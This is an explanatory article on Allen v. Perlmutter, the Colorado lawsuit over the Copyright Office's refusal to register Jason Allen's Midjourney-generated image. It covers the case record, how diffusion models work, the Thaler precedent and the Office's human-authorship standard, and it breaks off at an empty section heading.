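# Allen v. Perlmutter: the lawsuit over copyright in an image made with Midjourney

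## The lawsuit and the law behind it

*Allen v. Perlmutter* is a lawsuit in the federal district court in Colorado over the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal to register a digital picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Jason Allen made the picture in 2022 with Midjourney, a program that generates images from a typed description, or prompt. He entered prompts at least 624 times and chose one of the resulting pictures. Then he edited and enlarged it, and applied to register the result as his own work. The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own additions if he gave up any claim to the rest. Allen declined, and he sued in September 2024 after the Office had refused registration three times.

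Judge William J. Martínez must decide whether the refusal was lawful. Allen argues that he is the author of the whole finished image because it gives visible form to a picture he had in mind. In its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. Copyright Office argues that a machine produced the visual expression in the Midjourney image, so Allen is not its author. It adds that he "likely could have successfully registered" the finished image had he disclaimed that part. Both sides accept that people can hold copyright in things they make with the help of AI, but they disagree about whether writing prompts and rejecting hundreds of results makes a person the author of the final image.

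The answer matters to thousands of other people. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that an AI system cannot itself be an author. But the law firm Munck Wilson points out in *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* that the court did not decide when a person who contributed to an AI-generated work can claim it. Allen's case raises that question. The Office examines about half a million applications a year. By its own count, it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by January 2025 and thousands of works made with AI a year later. If Allen wins, people in his position could claim the generated material as well as their own additions. If the Office's view prevails, an image that comes straight from prompts like his has no copyright owner in the United States, and anyone may copy it.

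A ruling by the district judge would not bind other courts, although the losing side can appeal to the Tenth Circuit, whose decisions bind the federal courts in Colorado and five other states. The Office also wrote in a footnote that the case does not concern the models released from early 2025 onwards, which let a user edit an image step by step in plain English. The Office says that with the 2022 version of Midjourney, Allen could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again. If the Office wins on those facts, a court could still reach a different answer about later tools.

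### The people

Allen lives in Colorado, where he displays and sells art that he makes with AI tools. In August 2022, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won him first place and $300 in the emerging artists' digital art category at the Colorado State Fair. He had disclosed that he used Midjourney. The two judges later said they had not known it was an AI system but would have given him the prize anyway. Allen's application for registration did not mention AI, and the Copyright Office learned from press coverage of the prize that he had used Midjourney.

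The U.S. Copyright Office, a federal agency inside the Library of Congress, administers copyright law, keeps the register of claims and advises Congress. In early 2023 it opened a broad inquiry into AI, which drew more than 10,000 comments from 67 countries, according to its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Office was working out its general policy while it ruled on Allen's picture. It published its guidance on registering works with AI-generated content in March 2023, between its first and second refusals of his claim.

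Shira Perlmutter was Register of Copyrights, the head of the Office, when Allen sued. The Trump administration dismissed her in May 2025, and she challenged the dismissal in court. The appeals court in Washington ruled in September 2025 that she could stay in office for the time being, and in January 2026 the government's request that the Supreme Court suspend that ruling was still pending. Because Allen sued her in her official capacity, a new Register would change the name of the case but not the legal question.

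According to *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a page on the case from the legal news service Law360, Allen's first lawyer asked to withdraw in April 2025 over unpaid bills. The court refused, and within days Allen had a new lawyer. His present lawyer, Ryan Abbott, also represented Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who brought the *Thaler* case. Thaler named an AI system as the author of his picture and lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on March 2, 2026. Allen names himself as the author, so he can win without persuading any court to accept a non-human author.

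### What copyright protects and what registration adds

The U.S. Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in their writings for a limited time. Congress first used that power in 1790. The current statute, the Copyright Act of 1976, protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression." A work is fixed once it is in a lasting form, such as a printed page or a computer file, and nobody disputes that the finished image meets that condition. The author's rights, which include the rights to copy and distribute the work, begin when the work is created and generally last until 70 years after the author's death.

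Registration is a separate and voluntary step. The applicant fills in a form that names the author, and sends the Office a copy of the work. The Office must register the claim if the work qualifies for copyright and the application is in order, and it must refuse if either condition fails. A certificate gives its holder a head start in court. The judge presumes that the work contains material copyright can protect, that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true, including who the author is, so an opponent has to prove otherwise. Registration is also generally a condition of suing for infringement, as the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes. (The project is the group behind Thaler's case.)

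Allen (2024) says in *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial* that the lack of a certificate has cost him money. He describes a man in Australia who copied the entire picture into his own artwork and wrote on Facebook that "as the IP never vested in Jason, no theft has occurred." He also found an unauthorised reproduction for sale on Etsy.

The refusal is a smaller obstacle than these examples suggest. Allen quotes a 2002 decision, *Paul Morelli Design v. Tiffany*, in which a federal court in Pennsylvania observed that an applicant may sue for infringement even after the Office has refused registration. Allen could therefore sue the copiers today. But without the presumption, he would have to prove his authorship, and the copiers could cite the Office's decision against him. A certificate would not give him any rights he lacks. If Allen is not the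 author of the Midjourney image, the man in Australia was right about most of what he copied.

### Ideas and expression

Copyright protects the form an author gives an idea, which lawyers call "expression," but not the idea itself. Allen says he began with a vision of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets, performing opera on the stage of a grand theatre with a large circular window looking out on the world beyond. Anyone may paint that scene, even after seeing his picture. Copyright can protect only a particular rendering of it, including where each figure stands, how the dresses fall, and where the light comes from.

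The Supreme Court has tied the meaning of "author" to this distinction. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a case about a photograph, it described an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin." In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a dispute over a commissioned sculpture, it described the author as the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression." Allen relies on the 1884 wording and says the picture owes its origin to him. The Office accepts both definitions but relies more on the later one, arguing that Midjourney translated the idea into the picture.

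Much then depends on whether Allen's prompts contained ideas or expression. He has never disclosed their text, but he told the Office that they covered the subject, the type of scene, the genre, the tone, the composition, the use of colour, the style or era and how lifelike the image should look. The Office treats all of this as ideas. It also points out that Allen wrote in his own motion that he "refined this idea over 600 times." That is a weak argument, since people use the word "idea" loosely and Allen was not conceding the case.

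The Office's better argument is that the categories are general. A request for soft light, muted colours and a calm mood fits many very different pictures, so whoever or whatever settles on one of them makes choices that the request did not contain. But some descriptions are more specific than others. "An opera in space" is plainly an idea, while instructions that fixed the place, pose and dress of every figure would be much harder to dismiss as merely an idea. Allen chose to withhold the wording of his prompts, so it is difficult to say how specific they were.

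### Originality and the *Feist* decision

The leading case on the word "original" concerned a telephone directory. Rural Telephone Service, a phone company in Kansas, published the names, towns and numbers of its customers. Feist Publications, which produced directories for larger areas, copied listings without permission. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled for Feist because names and numbers are facts, which have no author, and alphabetizing them took no creativity.

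Under the Court's test, the author must have created the work independently, without copying it from someone else, and the work must show at least a minimal degree of creativity. For creativity, "even a slight amount will suffice." Allen emphasizes this low threshold in his motion of August 2025, as quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). He writes that nobody could call his picture "garden variety," the Court's phrase for Rural's directory, when it "literally won a state art competition."

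Allen is surely right about that, but it does little to help his case. The Office answers that it never found the picture uncreative and that it does not consider artistic merit when it examines a claim. The prize is therefore irrelevant, as poor artistic quality would have been.

The Office disputes the other half of the test, whether the creativity in the picture is Allen's. The Court also held in *Feist* that copyright extends only to those components of a work that are original to the author. Someone who selected and arranged the entries of a directory in an inventive way would own the selection and arrangement, but not the phone numbers. The low threshold for creativity could help Allen claim the edits he made in Photoshop, which the Office was prepared to consider anyway. To claim the whole picture, he has to show that the expression in the Midjourney image came from him, which is a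 separate question from whether it is creative enough. Allen would reply that his choices of scene, tone and colour are visible in the image, and that *Feist* requires only a trace of creativity. That reply works only if those choices count as expression rather than ideas.

In *Feist*, the Supreme Court also rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which some lower courts had granted copyright to compilers as a reward for hard work. Effort alone is therefore not enough for copyright, which is awkward for the complaint because Allen discusses his effort at length. He estimates that Midjourney took a minute to generate each of the 624 sets of images and that he took an average of ten minutes to review each set, for a total of 114.4 hours. He also compares his 624 attempts with the world record for the most takes of a film scene with dialogue, which he gives as 148.

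As a measure of labour, the figure of 624 revisions has no legal weight. In the later motion, according to IPWatchdog's summary, Allen instead offers the prompts as evidence that he was making creative decisions in pursuit of a definite mental picture. That is a legitimate argument under *Feist*, but the number of revisions alone is not enough to support it. A person may revise a prompt 624 times because each change brings the image closer to what he wants, or because he cannot steer the image and has to keep trying until he gets a lucky result. The Office takes the second view. Evidence of what each revision changed would help to decide between the two explanations.

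The Tenth Circuit applied the same principle in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), which binds Judge Martínez. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote there that courts assessing originality "look only at the final product, not the process." The Office quotes this to argue that Allen's hours of work don't count toward originality. The quotation is in slight tension with the Office's own decision, which depended on how the Midjourney image was made. The two are probably compatible, because the finished picture shows whether anything in it is creative, but when a person and a machine both contributed, one has to look at the process to learn whose creativity it was.

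### From the application to the pending motions

Allen sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge federal agencies' decisions and requires judges to set aside those that are arbitrary or contrary to law. The two sides have since filed cross-motions for summary judgment, each asking the judge to rule in its favour without a trial.

The dates of the refusals below come from Allen's complaint. The dates of court filings up to March 2025 come from the tracking service PacerMonitor's copy of the docket, and later ones come from the Artificial Inventor Project.

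| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2022 | Allen's picture wins its category at the Colorado State Fair |
| September 21, 2022 | Allen applies to register the finished image |
| December 13, 2022 | The Office refuses for the first time |
| June 6, 2023 | The Office refuses again after Allen asks it to reconsider |
| September 5, 2023 | The Review Board, the Office's last internal level of appeal, issues the final refusal |
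| September 26, 2024 | Allen files his complaint |
| February 27, 2025 | The Office files the administrative record, the documents it had when it decided |
| August 25, 2025 | Allen moves for summary judgment |
| September 3, 2025 | Edward Lee, a law professor, files an amicus brief (a brief from someone outside the case) in support of Allen |
| January 16, 2026 | The Office opposes Allen's motion and files its own |
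| February 27, 2026 | Allen replies |

A second page from the Artificial Inventor Project, *Allen v Perlmutter*, wrongly attributes the January 16, 2026 filing to Allen. The Copyright Office filed it, as the filing's text makes clear and as The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026) reported a week later.

The Office's reasons varied somewhat over time. Before the first refusal, the examiner told Allen that he had added "new creative authorship" to the Midjourney image and invited him to limit his claim to that. But in the refusal of December 2022, the Office attributed "all of the pictorial and graphic content" to the AI. By June 2023 it was again offering to register the Photoshop edits. The Review Board then based the final refusal on the narrower ground that the finished image contained more than a trivial amount of AI-generated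 material, which Allen would not disclaim. The court reviews only the Board's decision, so the earlier differences probably matter little, though they suggest the Office was still deciding how to treat images of this kind.

The case moved between judges before it reached Judge Martínez. Allen wanted discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other. But in January 2025 Judge S. Kato Crews moved the suit to the court's special docket for challenges to agencies, noting that such cases typically stay within the administrative record. In March, Judge Robert Blackburn, who managed that docket, found that the discovery dispute was too closely tied to the merits for him to settle, and had the clerk randomly assign a new judge.

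Allen completed the briefing when he filed his reply in February 2026. The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of that year. Law360 listed no decision as of June, and it appears that no hearing or ruling had been reported by early December.

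## How the image was made and what the record shows

Much of what the U.S. Copyright Office knew about how Allen worked came from two emails. His lawyer at the time, Tamara Pester, sent them in September and October 2022, after an examiner asked how he had used Midjourney. The Review Board quoted them at length in *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register Théâtre D’opéra Spatial* (2023), the letter explaining the Office's final refusal. Pester also signed the complaint two years after she sent the emails, and its account differs from theirs in several places.

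The two sides mostly agree on the basic steps in making the image. In its January 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted 13 of the 21 paragraphs in Allen's statement of facts for the purposes of the motion. It objected that the other eight were argumentative and did not match the record.

### From a prompt to four candidates

Allen began his prompt with what he called a "big picture description" of the subject, then added a second one to tell the software that he was combining two ideas. He then added terms for genre, tone, colour and so on, and a "writing technique" that he had worked out through testing and used to make the image "pop." He finished with parameters, which are typed settings for things like the shape of the picture and how much computing time to use. He did not tell the Office which parameters he had used.

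Midjourney then returned four candidate pictures in a two-by-two grid. Allen states in the complaint that this took about a minute, and in a footnote that he was using the "fast" mode of version 2.

### How diffusion works

Midjourney has not published the design of its models, but the Board described the process as diffusion, a well-known method. Developers start with a huge collection of captioned pictures. They mix each picture with random visual noise, like television static, in known proportions that range from a trace of noise to almost all noise. They train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to estimate the noise in each mixture with the help of the caption. After each batch, they adjust the numbers slightly, and they continue until the estimates are good.

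To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise as it did in training, and the program removes a fraction of that estimate. These two steps are repeated, often dozens of times. The starting noise contains no hidden picture, but each repetition makes it slightly more like the training pictures, until it becomes a clean image.

The prompt affects the image during those steps. The program splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), converts them to numbers and feeds these to the network, which shifts every estimate towards pictures whose captions resembled the prompt. Many diffusion systems strengthen the effect by making each estimate twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerating the difference. The words influence the whole picture at once. A user who asks for a woman in a red dress on the left may not get one there, particularly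 with a model from 2022.

The random starting noise determines much of what the prompt doesn't specify. A patch of noise slightly darker than its surroundings may become a doorway in one picture and a figure in another, which is why one prompt can produce four different candidates. Running the same model again with the same prompt, settings and noise would normally produce the same picture or a very similar one.

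Many image generators let the user set the seed, a number that fixes the random noise an image starts from. Someone who keeps the seed and changes one word of the prompt can see fairly clearly what that word does. If Allen worked that way, it would support his claim that he was steering the picture, but he does not mention a seed in the complaint.

The training pictures determine what the network can produce, including how a Victorian dress looks in its images and what usually surrounds a stage. The Board quoted Midjourney's documentation, which describes the system as comparing a prompt with its training data. That description is loose, because after training the network normally has no access to the pictures and uses only the numbers that training adjusted.

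The Board concluded that "most of the form" of a Midjourney image comes from outside forces such as the training data and the noise. That is reasonable for short prompts, but that share depends on how much a prompt specifies, and the Board had not seen Allen's. It also relied on documentation it consulted in September 2023, more than a year after Allen made the picture. The basic method was probably the same in Midjourney's version 2, but the options and the quality of the results may have differed.

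### 624 rounds

Allen says he studied each set of four pictures to see which parts of his instructions had taken effect. Then he rephrased, added or deleted words, and gave more emphasis to anything that was missing. He also noted how the position of a word changed the result and found that parts of a prompt sometimes had no effect.

Pester told the Office that Allen had "input numerous revisions and text prompts at least 624 times." The Board shortened this to "over 600 prompts," and Allen refers to "624 prompts" in the complaint. But the original wording might also include times he reran the same prompt or asked for variations on an image, so he may have used fewer than 624 different prompts.

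Press reports from the time give different totals. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair*, published about a week after the prize, reported that Allen spent roughly 80 hours on his entry and chose three favourites from more than 900 renderings. At four pictures a round, 624 rounds would have produced 2,496 pictures. Allen may have counted each grid of four as one rendering and included the grids for all three pictures he entered.

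The complaint also gives a longer time than the 80 hours reported in 2022. Its total is 114.4 hours, made up of 624 minutes of generation and 6,240 of review. Allen allows ten minutes for each review, the midpoint of his estimate of 5 to 15 minutes. The total would be 62.4 hours at 5 minutes a review and 166.4 at 15, so 114.4 is a rough figure. The 80 hours reported in 2022 fall within that range and would mean a little under seven minutes a review. Allen adds that he spent further time wording the prompts. Effort alone cannot earn him a copyright, and the Board did not discuss his hours.

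The Office argues more convincingly in its brief that nothing in the record indicates that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. This is probably right about the software, because a new prompt normally starts from fresh noise and the program carries nothing over from the last attempt. But Allen remembered the earlier results and used them to choose his next words.

With Midjourney's "variations" feature, Allen chose a candidate and the program generated four more pictures similar to it in style and composition. The one he accepted became the Midjourney image. The U.S. Copyright Office lists this step after the prompting, but it is unclear whether Allen used the feature once or throughout. Either way, it complicates the Office's claim that he could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again, because he could also keep the general arrangement of a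 picture he liked and look at alternatives for the details. Allen does not describe the feature in the complaint, although it is the clearest case of one round building on another.

It is also unclear whether Pester accepted the picture because it came close to his plan or because he simply liked it. He told the Office that he "was aesthetically attracted to it," that it was similar to what he had intended and that he wanted to develop it further. In the complaint he writes that he was "somewhat satisfied" with the last four pictures.

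### Enlargement and editing

Allen first enlarged the image with Midjourney's Upscaler. He then opened it in Photoshop and erased what he regarded as flaws: a crack in the floor by the central figures' feet, a deformed tower, a dark scar in the cityscape and a blemish in the sky. He filled the gaps with Photoshop's content-aware tools, then used its brush, blur and sharpening tools. Finally, he enlarged the picture again with Gigapixel AI, a separate program, and printed it on canvas for the fair.

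Content-aware tools can fill a gap with little or no direction from the user. The Board noted that an older version copied patches from the surrounding area, while a newer one uses machine learning to create the missing material, so some of Allen's repairs may also be partly machine-made. The Board decided it knew too little about his Photoshop work to say whether that work would qualify for copyright.

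The edits sound more substantial in the complaint, where Allen writes that he used Photoshop "to add additional elements" but names none. The Board had already summarized his 2022 account as including "new visual content," so the claim was not entirely new, but the four examples he gave the Office are all repairs. The Office describes the subjects, poses, composition and lighting of the two images as nearly identical, and its brief prints them side by side for the judge to compare.

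In the complaint, Allen also says he used Gigapixel before Photoshop, but the Board and Smithsonian magazine both put Photoshop first. He may have confused Gigapixel with Midjourney's Upscaler, which he did use before the edits. The order matters little, because Allen conceded to the Board that Gigapixel "doesn't introduce new, original elements into the image."

### What Allen asked Midjourney to show

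More importantly, Allen's accounts of the picture's contents differ. He gave the examiner only general categories in 2022, but in the complaint he describes the opera scene itself, down to the audience and the circular window, and says he "selected and arranged" its elements. The Office writes in its brief that he did not claim to have specified the number of people, the types or colours of the dresses, the content of the background or the placement of the lights. That is a fair reading of his 2022 description, but in the complaint he does claim to have specified some of these details.

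The complaint is weak evidence on this point. It consists of allegations, and Allen had owned the picture for two years when he filed it, so he could have taken the details from the finished image. He also gives two versions of the scene. In one, the women perform while an audience watches, and in the other, they stare through a portal in the centre of the hall. The second is closer to the journalist Matthew Gault's 2022 description, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, of "classical figures in a Baroque hall" looking through a round viewport at a bright landscape.

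There is some earlier evidence that Allen had a plan. Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition* reports that he wanted the program to portray "a Victorian-style woman in a frilly dress wearing a space helmet," so he probably did not invent the theme for the lawsuit. But that description includes only one woman and no theatre, audience or window. Allen may have had those in mind from the start without the reporter mentioning them, or he may have first seen them in Midjourney's pictures.

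Munck Wilson, summarizing the complaint and the later motion, says that Allen built the scene in stages, choosing the colours and style, arranging the women on stage, prompting for the helmets, and using further prompts to add the theatre, audience and window. Proof of that sequence would help his case a good deal. But in the complaint he lists these elements without saying that he added them one at a time. In the process he described to the Copyright Office, a new prompt produced new pictures rather than altering an existing one.

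The judge will normally consider only what the Office had when it decided. That included the figure of 624, the list of categories, the description of the edits, the Midjourney image, and the finished image. The calculation of 114.4 hours and the detailed account of the scene come from the complaint. Allen kept closer to the record in his August 2025 motion. IPWatchdog reports that he quoted the Office's summary of his prompts as proof of his creative contribution.

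### The withheld prompts

Allen could have settled much of this by disclosing his prompts. The examiner asked for them in September 2022, and he refused because they were confidential. When he first asked the Office to reconsider, he added that disclosure could be like "explaining a magic trick," which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. But around the time of the prize, he had promised on Midjourney's Discord server to release his "special prompt" later, according to *Midjourney AI-Generated Art Wins Colorado State Fair Prize*, a 2022 article on the website Voicebot.

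The comparison with a magic trick is awkward for Allen because the Copyright Office does not judge how impressive a picture is, and he was in effect predicting that his contribution would look smaller if people could see it. A simple prompt may be hard to find, but that difficulty is evidence of his effort rather than of his creative contribution.

Allen gives better reasons in the complaint for keeping his prompts secret. He feared that the examiner, with no set standard for prompts, would use their number or complexity as a pretext for refusing registration. That worry was reasonable in September 2022, but less so after March 2023, when the Office published its guidance on AI-generated material. He also expected the Office to treat any prompt as an idea. He was probably right, but the Office drew that conclusion from his list of categories anyway, so he gained nothing by withholding the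 wording. Finally, he points out that painters do not have to submit a video of themselves painting. This is less persuasive, because there is rarely any doubt that a painter applied the paint.

Without the prompts, nobody can tell which features of the picture Allen asked for, because the finished image would look the same whether he requested a feature or Midjourney added it. If his last prompt called for a large circular window at the back of a stage, at least the idea of putting a window there came from him, and perhaps something of its form. If he typed only "opera" and "space" and the window appeared in one of the candidates, Midjourney produced it and he kept it.

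An expert who had the last prompt could run it many times on the same version of Midjourney and note which features recurred. The features that varied would probably come from the noise, and the rest would come from the words or from associations in the training data. Removing one word at a time would help to tell which. The earlier prompts could show whether Allen was working toward a fixed picture or changing his mind whenever an attractive result appeared.

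The missing prompts are a problem for the Office too. It admits that it could not compare Allen's final prompt with the result, so it has to argue from Midjourney's documentation and from pictures that other people made. But Allen had the prompts and chose to withhold them, and he has to persuade the judge that the Office was wrong to refuse registration.

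## The Office's test of human authorship

The Office holds that only a human being can be an author, and that Allen did too little to be the author of the Midjourney image. Lawyers on both sides discuss these two claims together as the "human authorship requirement." But the decisions that the Office cites under that heading mostly concern whether an author must be human, while Allen's case depends on how much a human must do to be the author.

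### Whether an author must be human

Stephen Thaler built a program that he called the Creativity Machine, and in 2019 he applied to register a picture it had made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. On the form, he named the program as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "created autonomously by machine." When the Office refused, Thaler agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but challenged the requirement of human authorship. He also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, a category in which the law treats an employer as the author of what an employee makes, and noted that companies already count as authors under this rule. The trial judge rejected this argument because the rule assigns ownership of an existing copyright, and she found that the picture had never had one.

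In court, Thaler added that he had instructed and directed the program. The trial judge would not consider this claim because it contradicted what Thaler had told the Office, and the appeals court did not consider it either. Allen has made a similar argument from the start.

The Copyright Act does not define "author," so in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett of the appeals court in Washington inferred from the rest of the statute that an author must be human. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no life. After an author dies, the right to end earlier transfers of the copyright passes to the author's widow or widower, children or grandchildren. The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither. Authors own the copyright as soon as they create a work, so they must be able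 to own property, and transferring the copyright requires their signature. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions, which a machine cannot do. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that people use.

Several of these points are weak on their own, as Millett acknowledged. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women could be authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights. Her conclusion depends on reading the provisions together, since they make sense for a human author but almost none for a machine. Companies have no heirs either, but the Act has separate rules for them, including a fixed term of 95 or 120 years, and none for machines.

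Millett also noted that the Office had required a human author before 1976, and she inferred that Congress kept that settled meaning when it used "author" again in the current Act. The Office adds in its January 2026 brief that the 1909 Act let "any person" secure copyright in "his" work. That is weak evidence, because statutes often use "person" to include companies.

The Office also cites three older appeals court decisions, which are less alike than they appear in its list. *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) concerned photographs that a monkey took of itself. The Ninth Circuit decided that the monkey could not sue under the Copyright Act, which is a narrower question than who can be an author. *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997) concerned a book whose words both sides believed came from spirits. The same court wrote that copyright was not meant for the "creations of divine beings" and that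 the book needed some element of human creativity. It found that element because people had chosen the questions to put to the spirits and had arranged the answers. This is fairly helpful to Allen, who also put requests to something that was not human. But the court protected the arrangement of a long collection of texts, while Allen claims everything inside a single picture.

*Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) is more useful to the Office because it clearly involved a person, an artist who had designed and planted a wildflower garden in a Chicago park. The Seventh Circuit denied the garden copyright, partly because works "owing their form to the forces of nature" are not eligible. Choosing the plants did not make the artist the author of what grew. The court also thought a living garden was too changeable to count as fixed, which is not an issue for Allen's image.

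### What *Thaler* left open

Millett did not decide how much a person must contribute. In a passage Munck Wilson quotes, she called disagreements about how much AI had contributed to a human author's work "neither here nor there," because Thaler had named a machine as the only author. She also left open whether the Constitution requires a human author.

*Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) quotes a passage from Millett that is more encouraging for people like Allen. (D. John Sauer is the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court.) Millett wrote that the rule does not prevent people from protecting works made with AI, so long as the author is "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence" and not the machine. Allen did use AI, but Millett was explaining that a user can be an author, and she did not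 say that every user is one. A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog reads a good deal into the passage when it concludes that the rule will have little practical effect because it comes down to nominally treating such a person as the author. The Office refused Allen's application even though he had put his own name on it.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026, but that refusal sets no precedent. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) describes the rule that a machine cannot be an author as apparently settled. That seems right in practice, although the D.C. Circuit's decision in Thaler's case does not bind Judge Martínez in Colorado. The government had also told the Supreme Court that Thaler's case concerned an image "for which no human author had been identified," a description that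 does not fit Allen's image.

Allen has not been entirely consistent. In the complaint, he accepts that the absence of substantial human involvement justified the refusal in *Thaler*. But the U.S. Copyright Office quotes a footnote in his later motion in which he says that the Act "contains no such requirement" of human authorship. In August 2025, Thaler could still ask the Supreme Court to adopt that view, so Allen may have wanted to keep the argument available. He doesn't need it, because he makes a better argument elsewhere in the same motion, that the requirement is beside the point because his picture "has a clear human author."

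He also complains that the Office has created a "black hole," in which neither the machine nor the person guiding it is the author. This accurately describes the Office's position on the Midjourney image, but it is a weak objection. Many things have no copyright owner, including the phone numbers in a directory and the flowers in the Chicago garden. If nobody's creative choices produced the expression in a picture, the lack of an owner is the intended result under copyright law.

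### How the wording changed

The Office took its test of how much a person must do from a passage in its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in June 1965. In that report, the Register of Copyrights, Abraham Kaminstein, told Congress that computers were raising difficult questions of authorship. He thought the crucial question was whether a work was basically human, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument," or whether the "traditional elements of ..." were "actually conceived and executed not by man but by a machine." His examples of these elements were literary, artistic or musical expression, and selection and arrangement.

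The Office later developed its rules in the *Compendium of U.S. Copyright Office Practices*, its manual for examining applications. It published guidance on AI-generated material in March 2023 and a long report on the subject in January 2025. The wording of the human authorship requirement differs in each document.

| Date | Document | What the Office asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Register's report on fiscal year 1965 | A work that is "basically one of human authorship" |
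| 1973 | *Compendium*, first edition | Origin in "a human agent" |
| 1984 | *Compendium*, second edition | Origin in "a human being" |
| 2021 | *Compendium*, current version | Human creation, which excludes random or automatic processes "without any creative input or intervention from a human author" |
| March 2023 | Guidance on AI-generated material | "Ultimate creative control" by the user where a machine produces the traditional elements |
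| January 2025 | Copyrightability report | Sufficient "human control over the expressive elements" |
| January 2026 | Brief in Allen's case | An author who "must conceive and execute the expressive elements of a work" |

The Office maintains that these are all one standard. They do all require a human source, but it is less clear that they require the same amount of human input. The 2021 exclusion alone would not cover Allen's image, because he gave Midjourney at least some creative input and the Review Board accepted that prompting can be creative. Under the 2023 guidance, some creative input is no longer enough, and the applicant must have controlled the resulting expression. The Office can fairly answer that the current *Compendium* also contains the 1965 passage, which suggests a stricter test.

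The examples in the *Compendium* do little to settle whether Allen's image has a human author. Allen describes two of them in his complaint. One is the transfer of a film from VHS to DVD, which adds nothing new, and the other is a weaving machine that produces irregular shapes without anyone choosing them. He is right that his work with Midjourney resembles neither, since Midjourney added a good deal of expression and he made many choices.

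In 1974 Congress set up a commission on new technology, known as CONTU. In its final report of 1978, the commission compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and saw no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer "in any way contributes authorship" to a work. Millett used this against Thaler, but it helps Allen, because if the computer contributes no authorship, any authorship in the picture must be his. His difficulty is that the commission based its view on the premise that a computer does only what someone directs it to do, in the way that person directs. That was a reasonable description of computers in 1978, but it doesn't fit Midjourney well, since Midjourney had to supply every detail that Allen's prompts left out.

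### The 2023 guidance

Under the Office's March 2023 guidance, an examiner first asks whether the AI's contribution comes from "mechanical reproduction" or from the author's own mental conception, to which the author gave visible form. The Office took both phrases from the Supreme Court's 1884 photography case. The Office will not register material if a machine produced its traditional elements of authorship and the user did not have ultimate creative control.

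The guidance applies this test to a request for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The result would probably be recognizable as a poem on that subject in roughly that style, but the program would determine the rhymes, the structure and the words of each line. Everything copyright protects would therefore come from the program, because copyright does not protect the subject or style that the user supplied. The example is convincing because the request is so short. It is less useful for deciding what happens when a user asks for a particular rhyme scheme, supplies the argument of each verse and rewrites the request after seeing every draft.

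The Office accepts some use of AI in artists' work. Sauer and colleagues point out that the guidance treats AI as one more creative tool, like guitar pedals in a recording. A person can also claim copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of generated material. The Office therefore considers each contribution to a work separately and assesses how far a person controlled its expression.

### The 2025 report

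The Office then asked the public for comments. About half of the replies dealt with whether generated material can have copyright, and the Office reported in January 2025 that the vast majority of these commenters thought existing law was adequate. They also agreed that material generated wholly by AI should have no protection. They disagreed about material to which a person had contributed, which is the kind at issue in Allen's case, so the broad agreement has little bearing on whether he should win.

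The Office concluded that prompts "do not alone provide sufficient control," given how generally available technology worked at the time. The word "alone" matters because a user may contribute something besides prompts. The Office was judging how well existing systems followed instructions, and it left itself room to decide differently if they improved.

The Office treats expressive inputs more favorably than text prompts. These inputs are the user's own works, such as drawings or photographs, given to the system along with a prompt. If the user's work remains perceptible in the output, the user keeps the copyright in that part. In an example the Office discusses, an artist fed a hand-drawn picture into an image generator, and its outlines were still visible in the result. The Office registered the artist's drawing as it appeared there, but not what the generator had added.

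Users can also claim creative changes they make to a generated image, or a creative arrangement of several images. The Office noted that some systems, including later versions of Midjourney, let users select and change one region of a picture. It thought such tools, unlike prompts alone, could let users control individual elements, but whether the changes were creative enough would depend on the case. Midjourney added that feature after Allen made his picture.

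Under these distinctions, someone who feeds a quick sketch into Midjourney could get a copyright in the lines that survive, while someone who goes through 624 rounds of written revisions gets none in the picture. Many people will find this unfair. The Office's reason is that the sketch already contains visible expression, which anyone can compare with the output, whereas a prompt is expression in words. According to Allen's complaint, the examiner indicated that Allen might be able to register the prompts by themselves. Allen did not want to, which is understandable, since a copyright in the text would not stop anyone from copying the picture.

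The Office's conclusion about prompts conflicts somewhat with its promise to judge every case separately. It will individually assess the work of someone who adds a drawing or makes edits, but in January 2025 its answer for a person who only writes prompts was the same whatever the prompts contained. The Office comes close to admitting this in its brief, where it argues that "no matter how detailed" Allen's secret prompt was, it must have left out major elements of the picture. That is probably true of the 2022 version of Midjourney, so disclosing the prompts might not have saved his application.

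The Office published the report 16 months after the Review Board's decision, so it cannot have been a reason for refusing Allen registration. The Office cites the report as evidence that its policy has been consistent.

### Allen's objections

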